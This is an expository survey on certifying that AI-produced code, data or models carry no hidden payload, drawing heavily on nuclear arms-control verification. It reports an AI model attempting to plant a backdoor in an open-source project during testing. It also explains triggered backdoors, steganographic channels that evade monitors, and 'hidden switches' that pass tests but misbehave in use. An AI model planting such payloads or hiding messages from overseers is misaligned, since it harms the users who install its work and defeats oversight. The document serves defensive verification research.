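# Verifying that an AI-produced artifact hides no payload

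## What a hidden payload is and what it means to certify its absence

Verifying that an artifact hides no payload means establishing that something another party made does what its maker declared and nothing more. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a software library that reads supplier invoices and adds them up. The library gives the right total for every invoice the company tries. The company must now decide whether to install it on machines that also hold customer records and passwords. It has learned from its tests that the library can add up invoices, but very little about whether the library does anything else.

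An artifact here is anything an AI system produces that people then use, such as code, a document, a dataset, a trained model, or a design for a chip or a protein. A payload is content or behaviour in the artifact that its declared purpose does not include and that someone put there to go unnoticed. That someone may be an outside attacker or the AI itself, and in either case the user sees an artifact that works. According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), attackers tampered with a release of LiteLLM, a library through which programs call language models, so that it ran a credential stealer whenever Python started. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in an open-source project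 during testing.

### Three kinds of payload

Payloads differ in their targets. The invoice library could contain code that runs on the buyer's machines under some special condition. Its text could carry a message for an outsider who knows how to read it, or a signal that changes a model later trained on it.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a special condition, called its trigger. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a paper on language models that write chip designs, gives the usual formal definition. For a trigger t, the model returns a malicious output on every input x that contains t and a benign output on every x that does not. The attacker needs the trigger to work reliably and the model to perform normally on everything else to avoid detection. Good results on ordinary tests are therefore weak evidence against a backdoor, because the attacker aims to produce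 them.

The theory of hidden messages, called steganography, began with the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, presented in 1983 and published the next year. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other only through couriers who work for the warden, and the warden lets a letter pass only if he can read all of it. An encrypted letter would give them away at once, so they need letters that look innocent but carry the plan. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) distinguishes cryptography, which conceals what a message says, from steganography, which conceals that there is a message.

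Hiding a payload in an artifact is like two prisoners exchanging secret messages in letters that pass through a warden. The AI is one prisoner, a later reader (a person or another AI system) is the other, and the buyer is the warden. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* describes two kinds of warden the buyer can be: a passive warden, who only observes and analyses, or an active warden, who alters whatever passes through to try to spoil any hidden message. If letters with a hidden message follow exactly the same probability distribution as letters without one, a passive warden cannot reliably detect the message with any statistical test.

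With AI output the warden is worse off still, because nobody has an agreed sample of innocent letters. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out the circle: to collect harmless specimens of a language model's reasoning, one must already be able to tell which specimens are harmless. Strange wording may be a by-product of training, and a coded passage may read perfectly well. They propose to measure effects instead. Give the same message to a receiver who may know the code and to a "sentinel" of similar ability who does not, and score both on some task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is

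Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

where I_rec and I_sen are the improvements that the message brings to the best attainable score of the receiver and of the sentinel. If the message lifts the receiver from 50 to 90 percent and the sentinel from 50 to 60, the gap is 30 points. In their controlled experiments the gap grew and shrank with the strength of the encoding, which is encouraging. But the method needs a receiver to test and a task on which the message would help, and the buyer of an invoice library has no idea who the receiver would be.

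A payload that acts on a model may do nothing when people run or read the artifact. Its effect shows up later, in a system that learned from the artifact. A model can pick up a trait even from data that seem unrelated to it, as the section on training data explains. Once the effect appears, the damage is hard to undo. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), an overview of the security of AI-written software, notes that nobody can inspect a model's weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state.

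### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One example proves that a payload exists. An analyst who has found the trigger, by skill or luck, can demonstrate it by running the library in front of the buyer. But the claim that the library has no payload covers every input, every possible reader and every model that anyone might train on the library. A failed search supports that claim only for the inputs, readers and models it checked.

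Suppose a backdoor's trigger is one particular value of a 64-bit number. A tester checking a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Random sampling works well against accidental faults. If 300,000 randomly drawn inputs all pass, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one input in 100,000 fails. But the failure rate is the wrong quantity to measure against an adversary. A backdoor with a single trigger value fails on one input in 18 billion billion, so it will almost certainly pass the sampling test and still do harm when somebody sends that value.

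Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it hides a payload (a later section gives the theorems). The theorems still allow narrower claims about one artifact, one restricted format, or one list of forbidden actions, and every method in use relies on a claim of this kind.

### Prover, verifier and two kinds of error

Cryptographers state such claims exactly, in terms of a prover and a verifier. The prover claims that the artifact is clean and has to convince the verifier, who decides whether to accept the claim. In the example, the buyer is the verifier, and the AI system or the firm that sells its work is the prover. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* suggests a version of this in which AI agents that change something sensitive, such as access-control code, could submit the change with evidence that it satisfies the stated security rules.

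*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) defines the two properties that any such procedure needs. Completeness means the verifier accepts a valid item with high probability. Soundness means the verifier rejects an invalid item with high probability "in spite of deception efforts that the host might undertake", where the host is the prover. Most of the difficulty comes from having to withstand deception. A scanner that catches 99 out of 100 known malicious libraries has not been shown to be sound, because the makers of those libraries may never have tried to get past it.

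*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) uses α for the rate at which clean items fail and β for the rate at which bad ones pass.

| | The check passes | The check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean artifact | Correct. Completeness: probability at least 1 − α | False alarm: probability at most α |
| Artifact with a payload | Missed payload: probability at most β | Correct. Soundness: probability at least 1 − β, whatever the prover does |

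Neither number is enough alone, because a check can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. Even with both numbers, the buyer can't work out how likely a failed check is to mean a real payload without knowing how common payloads are. If one library in a thousand carries a payload, α is 0.05 and β is 0.1, then fewer than two in a hundred failed checks come from libraries that carry one.

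Repeating the check can lower β. With β at 0.1, a payload passes three independent checks with probability 0.001. But honest provers also fail more often, because with α at 0.05 a clean item passes all three checks only about 86% of the time. The checks must also be independent. In the procedure that Philippe and colleagues describe, the independence comes from the inspector's random choices and from measurement noise. A program that scans a file in a fixed way returns the same verdict every time, so the buyer learns nothing by running it again.

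### What a certificate has to fix

A certificate of absence must specify four things: what counts as a payload, what the maker of the artifact could have done, what the verifier may see, and what error rate the parties tolerate. For the invoice library, it might certify that no input makes the library open a network connection or write outside its own folder, and that this holds even if the author knew exactly how the check works. The verifier would have the full source code and trust the compiler that turns it into a running program, and a library that breaks the rule would pass with probability at most one in a million. This certificate would be useful, but it would not cover wrong totals, messages in the text of the code, or signals for later models. A buyer who worries about those needs a different certificate.

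The parties to an agreement have to settle what counts as a payload. In the scheme of Philippe and colleagues, the treaty parties decide how large a difference between two objects is "significant". Glaser and colleagues criticize inspections that test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, because once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which diversions will escape detection. An agreed limit may also fail to address the danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that one can robustly verify that a model scores below some limit on a risk test and still need a separate analysis of whether that limit is adequate.

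Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows the method and lacks only the key, a principle Anderson and Petitcolas trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. It seems sensible to assume the same of an AI system that makes an artifact, since it may have read every published description of the check. A certificate that assumes a less capable maker guarantees less. *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, for example, assumes an attacker who controls neither the model's architecture nor its training process, so its defence offers no guarantee against a dishonest developer, who controls both. The paper also assumes that the defender has no access to the training data and cannot retrain the model, and can only change how it produces its output.

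How much error is tolerable depends on what a cheat loses if caught. Philippe and colleagues calculate that, with ten items and β at 0.1, a host who cheats in the way they describe escapes detection with probability 0.19, which they think may be low enough to deter a state. A state has a lot to lose from exposure, but someone who can offer tampered libraries under a new name every week has much less, so a buyer dealing with such a seller would want a far lower probability of escape.

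### Flaws that nobody planted

A hidden payload is, by definition, something that somebody put there to go unnoticed. Dangerous code can also appear without anyone intending it, and AI systems write some of it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined failed security repairs by AI agents and found that 52 of 170 introduced a new vulnerability. In ten of those 52, the agent had written a secret, such as a password or a signing key, directly into the code. An intruder who wanted a way back in might leave the same line. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes how agents can also introduce weaknesses unintentionally by copying patterns from the surrounding code.

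Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, sorted 50 documented flaws. To classify how each one arose, they first asked whether it was intentional. They admitted that "characterizing intention is tricky" but expected that people could tell intentional flaws from accidental ones in practice, since hardly anyone writes a Trojan horse (a program that poses as a useful service and abuses its user's rights) by mistake. That expectation is reasonable for a whole malicious program but much less so for a single line of code.

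Schneier (2014), in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?*, discussed a repeated statement in Apple's code for secure connections that made a procedure end early. He argued that a good backdoor is unlikely to be discovered, easy to deny and possible to plant with few accomplices, and he thought this flaw fit that description. He did not know whether it was deliberate, but said he would have planted a backdoor in just this way. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, thought the flaw was too clumsy to be the work of professionals. The code alone could not settle the question, and Schneier suggested checking Apple's records of who had changed the line.

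In a later and odder case, an AI model responded to a trigger that perhaps nobody planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. When told that it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the model wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 27.2 percent of the time, almost 50 percent above its baseline, although the location had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike, quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code when prompts touch on topics China considers politically*, thought it unlikely that the model had been deliberately trained to write insecure code, though the behavior resembles a leaky backdoor. It found it more plausible that training the model to respect the Chinese Communist Party's values had also affected the code it wrote.

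Many certificates hold regardless of intent. A proof that no input opens a network connection, for example, rules out both planted and accidental connections. Intent matters more to the choice of method and to what the buyer does after finding something. Landwehr and colleagues argued that more review and testing may work reasonably well against accidents but are much less likely to help against malice, where hiring trustworthy programmers may be more effective. If an AI-written flaw is accidental, the buyer can patch the line, but a deliberate payload casts suspicion on everything else the same model wrote, including the tests for its own code.

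### Why nuclear disarmament is the usual comparison

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. The state they inspect has excellent engineers and possibly a reason to cheat, and they may not open the object they are checking because warhead designs are secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* calls this a paradox because inspectors need high confidence that an item is authentic while learning nothing about it. Baker and colleagues apply both conditions to AI agreements, looking for checks that work against states determined to hide violations and that keep models, data and code confidential. A buyer of AI-written software faces a milder version of the problem when the supplier does not share the source code or the model.

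The two subjects also share a history. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge, but these signatures turned out to be able to carry hidden bits. Ten bits can identify one silo in 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Anderson and Petitcolas call the story of the prisoners a ruse, meant to interest academics in a problem whose real application was still classified.

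The comparison is weakest where inspectors rely on physical measurements. Plutonium emits neutrons and gamma rays, so an inspector can try to confirm that a container holds none by measuring its radiation. Malicious code has no similar physical property that distinguishes it from harmless code.

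## How inspectors confirm that an object is not a nuclear weapon

Inspectors under New START checked objects for the neutrons that plutonium emits. In this 2010 treaty, the United States and Russia limited their deployed long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that no binding limit has replaced it. Its neutron test is still worth studying because two states with little trust in each other agreed to rely on it.

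New START counted the warheads actually mounted on missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), each side could carry out ten short-notice inspections a year at bases with deployed launchers, choosing one missile each time and counting its warheads. If the front of the missile also carried objects that the host said were not warheads, the host could use a neutron detector to support the claim. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports the first use in Russia of detectors that Sandia National Laboratories built for this purpose.

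The two sides never had to agree on what a nuclear weapon is. Glaser (2023) explains in *Toward Verifiable Definitions of a Nuclear Weapon* that earlier definitions described what happens when a weapon explodes, which inspectors cannot check. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2020) describes a way around this problem. Anything the host declares to be a nuclear weapon counts as one, and any other object must either stay below an agreed radiation level or be visibly something else. Under a treaty that caps the number of weapons, the host gains nothing by declaring a dummy, because the dummy counts toward the cap. Inspectors therefore only have to catch weapons passed off as something harmless. If the treaty instead required the host to destroy warheads, the host could cheat by destroying dummies, so inspectors would have to confirm that each warhead was genuine.

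### The four-sigma test

A neutron detector never reads zero for long, because some neutrons are always present in the environment. The host's escorts therefore count the background first, at least 50 metres from the missile, for an agreed time between 5 and 150 seconds. They then place the detector near the object, at a point that the inspectors choose, and count for the same time. Glaser (2022), in *Passive Radiation Detection Techniques for Absence Measurements*, gives a simplified version of the rule. If B is the background count and M the count at the object, the object is non-nuclear when

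M ≤ B + 4√B.

The square root is the standard deviation, σ, of the count. Neutrons arrive independently of each other, so a count that averages B has a σ of √B. With a background of 400 counts, σ is 20 and the threshold is 480. An object that gives 470 counts passes, and one that gives 490 is an anomaly.

A harmless object will exceed a four-sigma threshold by chance about once in 30,000 measurements if the inspectors know the background exactly. They have only a noisy measurement of it, so the treaty had the escorts measure both the background and the object twice and compare the averages. Averaging two counts of about 400 halves the variance to 200, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20, the same as for a single count against a known background. With single counts of both, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 28, and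 a harmless object would fail roughly once in 400 measurements.

A real warhead is very unlikely to pass inspection. Glaser estimates that a plausible warhead containing plutonium emits about 100,000 neutrons per second, although his estimates range from 2,000 to 4 million depending on the warhead's composition and shielding.

### The Menzingen experiment

New START covered only deployed weapons, and its inspectors usually took measurements outdoors. Under a treaty that covered stored weapons, inspectors would have to work in bunkers full of closed containers. In March 2023, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research tried out such an inspection at a former air-defence base near Menzingen in Switzerland.

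*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a mock inspection of a base that measures about 600 by 400 metres and has 32 hardened bunkers. In the scenario, the parties to a treaty had agreed to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. Six people played inspectors sent to confirm that the base held none, six played the hosts, and six observed.

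The inspectors first walked the site with the host's diagram and found several structures it didn't show, including a bunker just like the declared ones. The hosts, following their script, refused to open that bunker, so the inspectors measured its door and photographed it with an instant camera. They then chose two declared bunkers to inspect inside. They looked into crates, had the hosts push in a tarpaulin to show that nothing stood under it, and partly lifted a container, which was too light to hold a weapon. Podvig calls visual inspection "surprisingly effective", but a host won't always agree to open a container.

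For the radiation measurements, the organisers had placed one container in each of four other bunkers. Two were empty, one held californium-252, which emits neutrons, and one held depleted uranium projectiles. The inspectors did not know which container was in which bunker.

They checked one pair of bunkers with a neutron detector and the four-sigma rule. For the other pair they used a sodium iodide detector, which registers gamma rays, connected to a small computer that a Princeton team had built. Gamma rays can reveal uranium, but the walls of a container may absorb them. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle et al., 2023) explains how the inspectors allowed for this. To measure how much radiation the container blocked, they counted gamma rays from a strong caesium-137 reference source with and without the container between it and the detector. They then removed the source and counted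 the gamma rays from the container itself in two energy ranges, one typical of plutonium and the other of uranium. The computer could return three results: absence confirmed, anomaly detected, or inconclusive if the shielding was too thick or the measurement too short.

| Bunker | In the container | Measurement | Count | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Nothing | Neutrons, 150 seconds | 45 | 28 | Anomaly |
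| 202 | Californium-252 | Neutrons, 150 seconds | 4,485 | 28 | Anomaly |
| 204 | Nothing | Gamma rays (plutonium range), 450 seconds | 130 above background | 146 | Absence confirmed |
| 205 | Depleted uranium | Gamma rays (uranium range), 300 seconds | 1,744 above background | 52 | Anomaly |

The inspectors found both sources easily. The californium emitted 90,000 to 95,000 neutrons per second, close to Glaser's estimate for a warhead, and produced 160 times the permitted count. The projectiles contained about 800 grams of uranium-238, the amount in 11 to 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

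The empty containers caused more trouble because nobody could move them. The inspectors had to measure the neutron background outside the bunkers, where they counted 13 neutrons in 150 seconds. That gave a limit of 13 + 4√13, or 28 after rounding up. They then counted 45 neutrons at the empty container in bunker 201. After the experiment, with all the sources gone, the team counted only 1.5 in the same bunker. Lepowsky and colleagues concluded that neutrons had leaked in from the californium next door. If the inspectors could have removed the container and measured the background inside the bunker, the leak would have raised both counts and the container would probably have passed.

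The four-sigma rule allows only for random variation in the counts. It does not account for a difference in background between where inspectors measure it and where the object stands. Such a difference decided the outcome at Menzingen. Although the host was honest, the inspection report concluded that the inspectors could not confirm the absence of nuclear weapons at the site.

The other empty container nearly caused a second false alarm. The computer used a looser limit this time, which allows one false alarm in a hundred in the team's earlier design. With a background of B counts, the permitted excess is 2.33√(2B), where the 2 accounts for noise in the background measurement. The background was 1,971 counts, so the limit was 146. The container's count was 130 higher than the background, a difference of only 7 percent. The inspectors had pointed the detector at the bunker wall to measure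 the background and at the doors to measure the container, and Lepowsky and colleagues think this change of direction is the most plausible reason for the excess. The detector had also gone from room temperature to about 5 °C, which can make its readings drift, but the team found no clear evidence that they did.

Podvig suggests that inspectors may have to move some items to a specially arranged area for measurement. He also recommends giving inspectors the right to enter every building inside the perimeter, however the host labels it on the diagram.

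### What a clean reading leaves open

Uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium, so a weapon made only with uranium could pass New START's neutron test. The United States and Russia accepted the test because each was confident that the other's warheads contained plutonium. An agreement between states that know less about each other's weapons would need gamma measurements too.

Highly enriched uranium is slower to detect than plutonium and easier to shield. Lepowsky, Jeon and Glaser (2021), in *The Absent-Minded Inspector*, simulated a kilogram of plutonium and four kilograms of highly enriched uranium behind the same thickness of lead. The detector needed 0.03 seconds to find the plutonium and more than 17 minutes to find the uranium. Shielding can hide gamma rays, but the reference source reveals heavy shielding, so a host who uses too much gets an inconclusive result instead of a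 clean one. The neutron test has no such safeguard. Glaser calculates that a thick enough layer of borated plastic stops about 90 percent of the neutrons from a plutonium source. New START relied on the inspected objects being unshielded and did not allow containers during the measurement.

The host also controls the site. Lepowsky and colleagues warn that a concealed radiation source could raise the background count, and with it the threshold, so that a real weapon passes. They suggest that inspectors sweep the room with detectors, look for cavities in the walls and floor, and measure in the middle of the room. The parties must also agree on the smallest object worth inspecting, because a state could keep its weapons partly disassembled, with the nuclear parts somewhere inspectors do not go. Some analysts called warheads with an insertable nuclear component, proposed in the United States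 in the 1980s, an "arms control nightmare".

Even a perfect measurement covers only the container in front of the detector. The Menzingen scenario dealt with declared storage sites, and Podvig notes that confirming absence across a whole country would mean opening virtually any facility to inspection. He thinks declared sites are enough for an agreement of this kind because states keep their weapons in secure, purpose-built facilities that satellites can recognise. But the host would have at least a day's notice and could move weapons out in that time. To test whether satellites could detect such a move, the organisers approached six commercial companies, two of which could supply images from the right period. One radar image showed what may have been a vehicle moving on the site.

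Podvig adds that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly. In most past cases, the most reliable sign of a violation was the host's refusal to cooperate or explain.

### Would the same test work for information?

The neutron test works largely because a nuclear weapon needs kilograms of plutonium or uranium. That leaves a wide gap between the background and the weakest signal expected from a weapon, and the parties can set the threshold there. They can also ignore any box too small to hold a weapon. A payload hidden in software has no comparable minimum size, and a backdoor may take up one line of a long program. A software buyer therefore can't set a threshold that separates every harmless file from every dangerous one.

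Plutonium also emits radiation continuously, and its owner can shield it but cannot stop it from decaying. A file emits nothing, and a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger arrives, so the person who planted it decides when there will be anything to detect. A well-hidden message may have no detectable signature at all. The buyer can still follow the gamma test in treating an object that blocks the measurement as unverified. For example, a company could refuse any program too obscure for its reviewers to follow, however well it runs. It is harder to find an equivalent for the background measurement. Inspectors at Menzingen got a wrong answer by measuring the background just outside the door, and for text from a language model there is no agreed sample of harmless output to measure.

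Software can be easier to inspect than a weapon because its contents need not be secret. An empty missile box contains no warhead design, so inspectors can measure it directly, and Lepowsky and colleagues expect that such inspections would need only simple equipment, if any, to protect secrets. An open-source library has no secrets either, and its buyer can read every line, which is far more access than a weapons inspector gets. The buyer loses that access if the supplier keeps its code or its model confidential.

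## Inspecting a secret object through an information barrier

An inspector needs far more detailed measurements to confirm that a warhead is genuine than to confirm that a box holds no warhead. A precise gamma-ray spectrum would identify the warhead convincingly, but it would also reveal the materials in it and their amounts, which the host has to keep secret. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which take the detailed measurement, compare it with an agreed standard inside a sealed device, and show the inspector only whether the object passed.

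In *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, MacArthur adds that the system must work reliably for its intended lifetime. Researchers had thoroughly studied reliable systems that protect secrets and reliable systems that convince inspectors, but not systems that must do both.

### From the detector to the light

One well-documented design comes from the Trilateral Initiative, an effort from 1996 to 2002 to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor material from Russian and American weapons while its form was still classified (Shea, *The Trilateral Initiative*). *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the measuring system that experts from the three parties specified.

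The host places a closed container in a shielded enclosure with two detectors. One counts neutrons and records how many arrive close together, which helps determine how much plutonium is present. The other is a germanium crystal that measures gamma-ray energies precisely enough to distinguish isotopes. Shielded cables carry the signals to a locked cabinet, where simple computers calculate the results and compare them with the agreed thresholds. A one-way link then passes a yes or no to the display outside. In MacArthur's version, the inspector sees a green light if the item matches the declaration and a red light if not.

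The computers have no disk drives. Their software is stored on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the measurements are held only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power, erasing the data.

The inspectors can watch the system work on unclassified samples. In this open mode they see all the raw data, while in secure mode they see only the answers. The watchdog is connected to the measuring equipment only through the power supply, so the equipment receives no signal indicating which mode it is in. That gives the inspectors some reason to expect the equipment to behave the same way in both modes.

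American laboratories built two prototypes and demonstrated them in 1999 and 2000. The builders spent much time on intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid diagnostic information from them too. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read error codes, through a one-way link that would assure inspectors the host was not tampering with the system. Scientists continued the work after the Initiative ended and demonstrated another prototype in 2009.

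### Attributes and templates

The Trilateral system tested three attributes: whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass of plutonium exceeded a threshold. A ratio that low is typical of plutonium made for weapons. The parties had not yet set the mass threshold in 2001, and Langner and colleagues expected it to depend on the stockpile under inspection.

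A host can cheat this test with plutonium that was never part of a weapon. Suppose the threshold is 2 kilograms and a real component contains 4. The host could present a plain lump of weapon-grade plutonium weighing slightly more than 2 kilograms, pass on all three attributes and keep the component. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) explains why the parties cannot simply tighten the limits. Warhead designs differ so much that a range wide enough for all of them also admits objects that are not weapons, and a range narrow enough to be useful would reveal classified information.

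The alternative is to compare each item with a template, a stored measurement of a reference item. The parties then agree only on how to make the comparison, and the template's values can stay secret and precise. Technicians at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, have used this method since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in closed containers. Sandia adapted it for treaty inspections in its Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS).

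TRIS uses a sodium iodide detector, which is sturdier than germanium but sorts gamma rays less finely. It also reduces the whole spectrum to a few counts, one for each band of energy. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, give the number of bands as 17, while Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, give it as 16. The device then calculates

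χ²ᵣ = (1/ν) Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where Nᵢ is the item's count in band i after subtracting the background, Tᵢ is the template's count, σᵢ² is the variance expected in their difference, and ν is the number of degrees of freedom, roughly the number of bands. The item passes if the result is below 4, which means that the counts typically differ by less than two standard deviations. Seager and colleagues add an allowance to the variance because warheads of the same type vary slightly in their isotopes. The allowance protects genuine warheads from false alarms, though it also gives a forger a little room.

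If the host supplies a fake as the reference item for a template, the device will approve every matching fake and reject the real warheads. Kane and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed weapon, since at least some of the weapons at an active base presumably work, or deriving it from measurements of many items that the host declares to be identical.

The host could also alter the template between inspections. To prevent this, TRIS signs the template with a key derived from two random numbers, one from the host and one from the inspector. Neither side can work out the key from its own number, and the key disappears when the device loses power.

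A forger could still build an object that merely produces the right spectrum. Glaser and colleagues accept that some strategies can defeat passive measurements, and propose using the template as a first check, with more demanding measurements of randomly chosen items later. Kane and colleagues would move a narrow-view detector along the container, so that a forger would have to reproduce the arrangement of the parts as well as their radiation.

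### Certification and authentication

Both the host and the inspector must trust the device. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) use "certification" for how the host makes sure that the device leaks no secrets, and "authentication" for how the inspector gains confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the item. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device alone, because the other might change it afterwards.

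Even a perfect barrier reveals some information, because each yes-or-no answer can carry one bit. The answers to k questions can therefore reveal up to k bits, enough to distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities. If inspectors could choose a new mass threshold for each question, they could halve the range of possible masses each time. Ten answers would narrow a range of 0 to 8 kilograms to about 8 grams. To prevent this, the host needs to fix the questions and limit their number before the first measurement.

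That limit holds only if nothing except the answer gets out. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, points out that a short counting time would reveal a strong radiation source, whatever the light showed. Glaser and colleagues suggest having the device withhold its result until an agreed time. Certifiers also test for radio signals, sound and stray signals on the cables.

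The inspector's problem is harder, because the barrier is itself an artifact that might hide a payload. Tolk describes a "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the device work correctly in tests and give altered results in actual use. Tolk notes that performance testing will not detect this kind of backdoor. Keeping the watchdog separate from the measuring equipment removes one possible trigger, the change from open to secure mode. But the samples that inspectors may examine openly can be quite unlike the secret items, so good results on those samples are only weak evidence that the device measures the secret items correctly.

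TRIS needs a lot of engineering to meet both demands. Its steel case holds two processors separated by a thick steel plate. The "red" processor handles the secret spectrum, and the "black" one operates a small keypad and screen. They communicate by light through pinholes in the plate, and once secret data are present they exchange only whole-number codes that stand for fixed messages. The inspector can scan the welds, whose random crystal patterns identify the case. To check the firmware (the software built into the device), the inspector enters a number, and each processor computes a short digest from that number and its firmware. The digests must match those from an identical device whose firmware the inspector knows to be correct.

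The first version still had gaps. *Next Generation TRIS*, a later Sandia paper, explains that the unit that sorted the detector's pulses sat outside the protected case, and that the firmware check did not cover data held in an internal logic chip. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon et al., 2024) describes a newer version that keeps the red and black sides.

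In 2020, Glaser and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. The United States had once certified one for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

### Making the device harder to rig

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose that the host and inspector design the device together, with no "black boxes" (parts that one side does not fully understand). The host then certifies several copies. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes one or more others home to dismantle. Both sides seal the rest as spares.

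Suppose there are ten copies and the inspector dismantles one. The host does best by rigging five, which gives a 28 percent chance that the working copy is rigged and the dismantled one is clean. If the inspector dismantles two, the host does best by rigging three, and the chance of success falls to 17.5 percent. These figures assume that dismantling always reveals the change and that nobody swaps a device after the draw. Random selection also gives no protection against a flaw in the shared design, which every copy would contain. MacArthur and colleagues add that guarding the devices can be cumbersome and expensive, and that the practical details of random selection are not well understood.

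The inspector must take the copies home before the inspection, because a host will not release a device that has measured a real warhead. Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. The purchases should include the compilers. Inspectors can read the source code as well, but people can write malicious code that looks innocent, as a contest described in a later section shows.

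In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) divide the work differently. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, the inspector supplies its firmware, and each party brings its own black side to receive the result. The host can be confident that the hardware has no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows which calculation the firmware should perform. The inspector must still find out whether the host's hardware runs that firmware, and the host must still make sure that the firmware cannot leak secrets through its answers.

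Glaser and colleagues prefer very old parts. Their device uses a 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and stores the template on a punched card instead of a memory chip. Someone who made a chip in the 1970s could hardly have planted a switch for a warhead inspection decades later, and a simple card reader is relatively easy to authenticate. The device displays a digest of the card's contents at every inspection, so the inspector can compare digests to confirm that the card has not changed. The host fills part of the card with arbitrary bits so that the inspector cannot guess the template from the digest.

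The two sides can also lay a mask over the card to expose selected holes. For example, they might reveal the count in the energy band that the device uses for calibration, in case the host has hidden a radiation source nearby to distort it. In a test, a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball passed all 100 measurements with a good margin. This showed that the device reliably recognises a genuine item, but the test did not include an adversary trying to pass off a fake.

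### Carrying the idea over to AI

A supplier that won't show a buyer the source code of the invoice library might still let a sealed system read it, if the system outputs only a verdict. To judge whether the program does anything undeclared, the system would need something closer to a skilled reader's judgment than to the fixed calculation that is enough for comparing two spectra.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a language model could be that reader. In a "trusted capable model environment", the parties agree on a model, its exact instructions, the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may give. The model keeps no memory of what it reads. In the paper's simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a number, and the model may answer only "first" or "second".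 For the invoice library, the model could read the source code and answer only whether any part of it opens a network connection. The supplier would then reveal one bit, if the system has no other leaks.

The buyer has to trust much more than when using a radiation detector. Shumailov and colleagues assume that the environment is secure, that its limits on inputs and outputs work, and that someone has already vetted the model for known vulnerabilities and backdoors. Vetting a large model for backdoors is probably harder than checking the library. The model must also be good enough at the task, and because people state such tasks in ordinary language, nobody can fully prove completeness or soundness. If the model is public, a dishonest supplier can test code on its own copy until it finds some that the model misjudges.

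Parts of such a system exist. Some processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area that the machine's owner cannot read and that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Shumailov and colleagues think people could build practical versions with enclaves. But they found that the AI chips of the time, Nvidia's H100 and H200, could not by themselves keep data in memory confidential or guarantee that the model retained nothing. Operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between uses.

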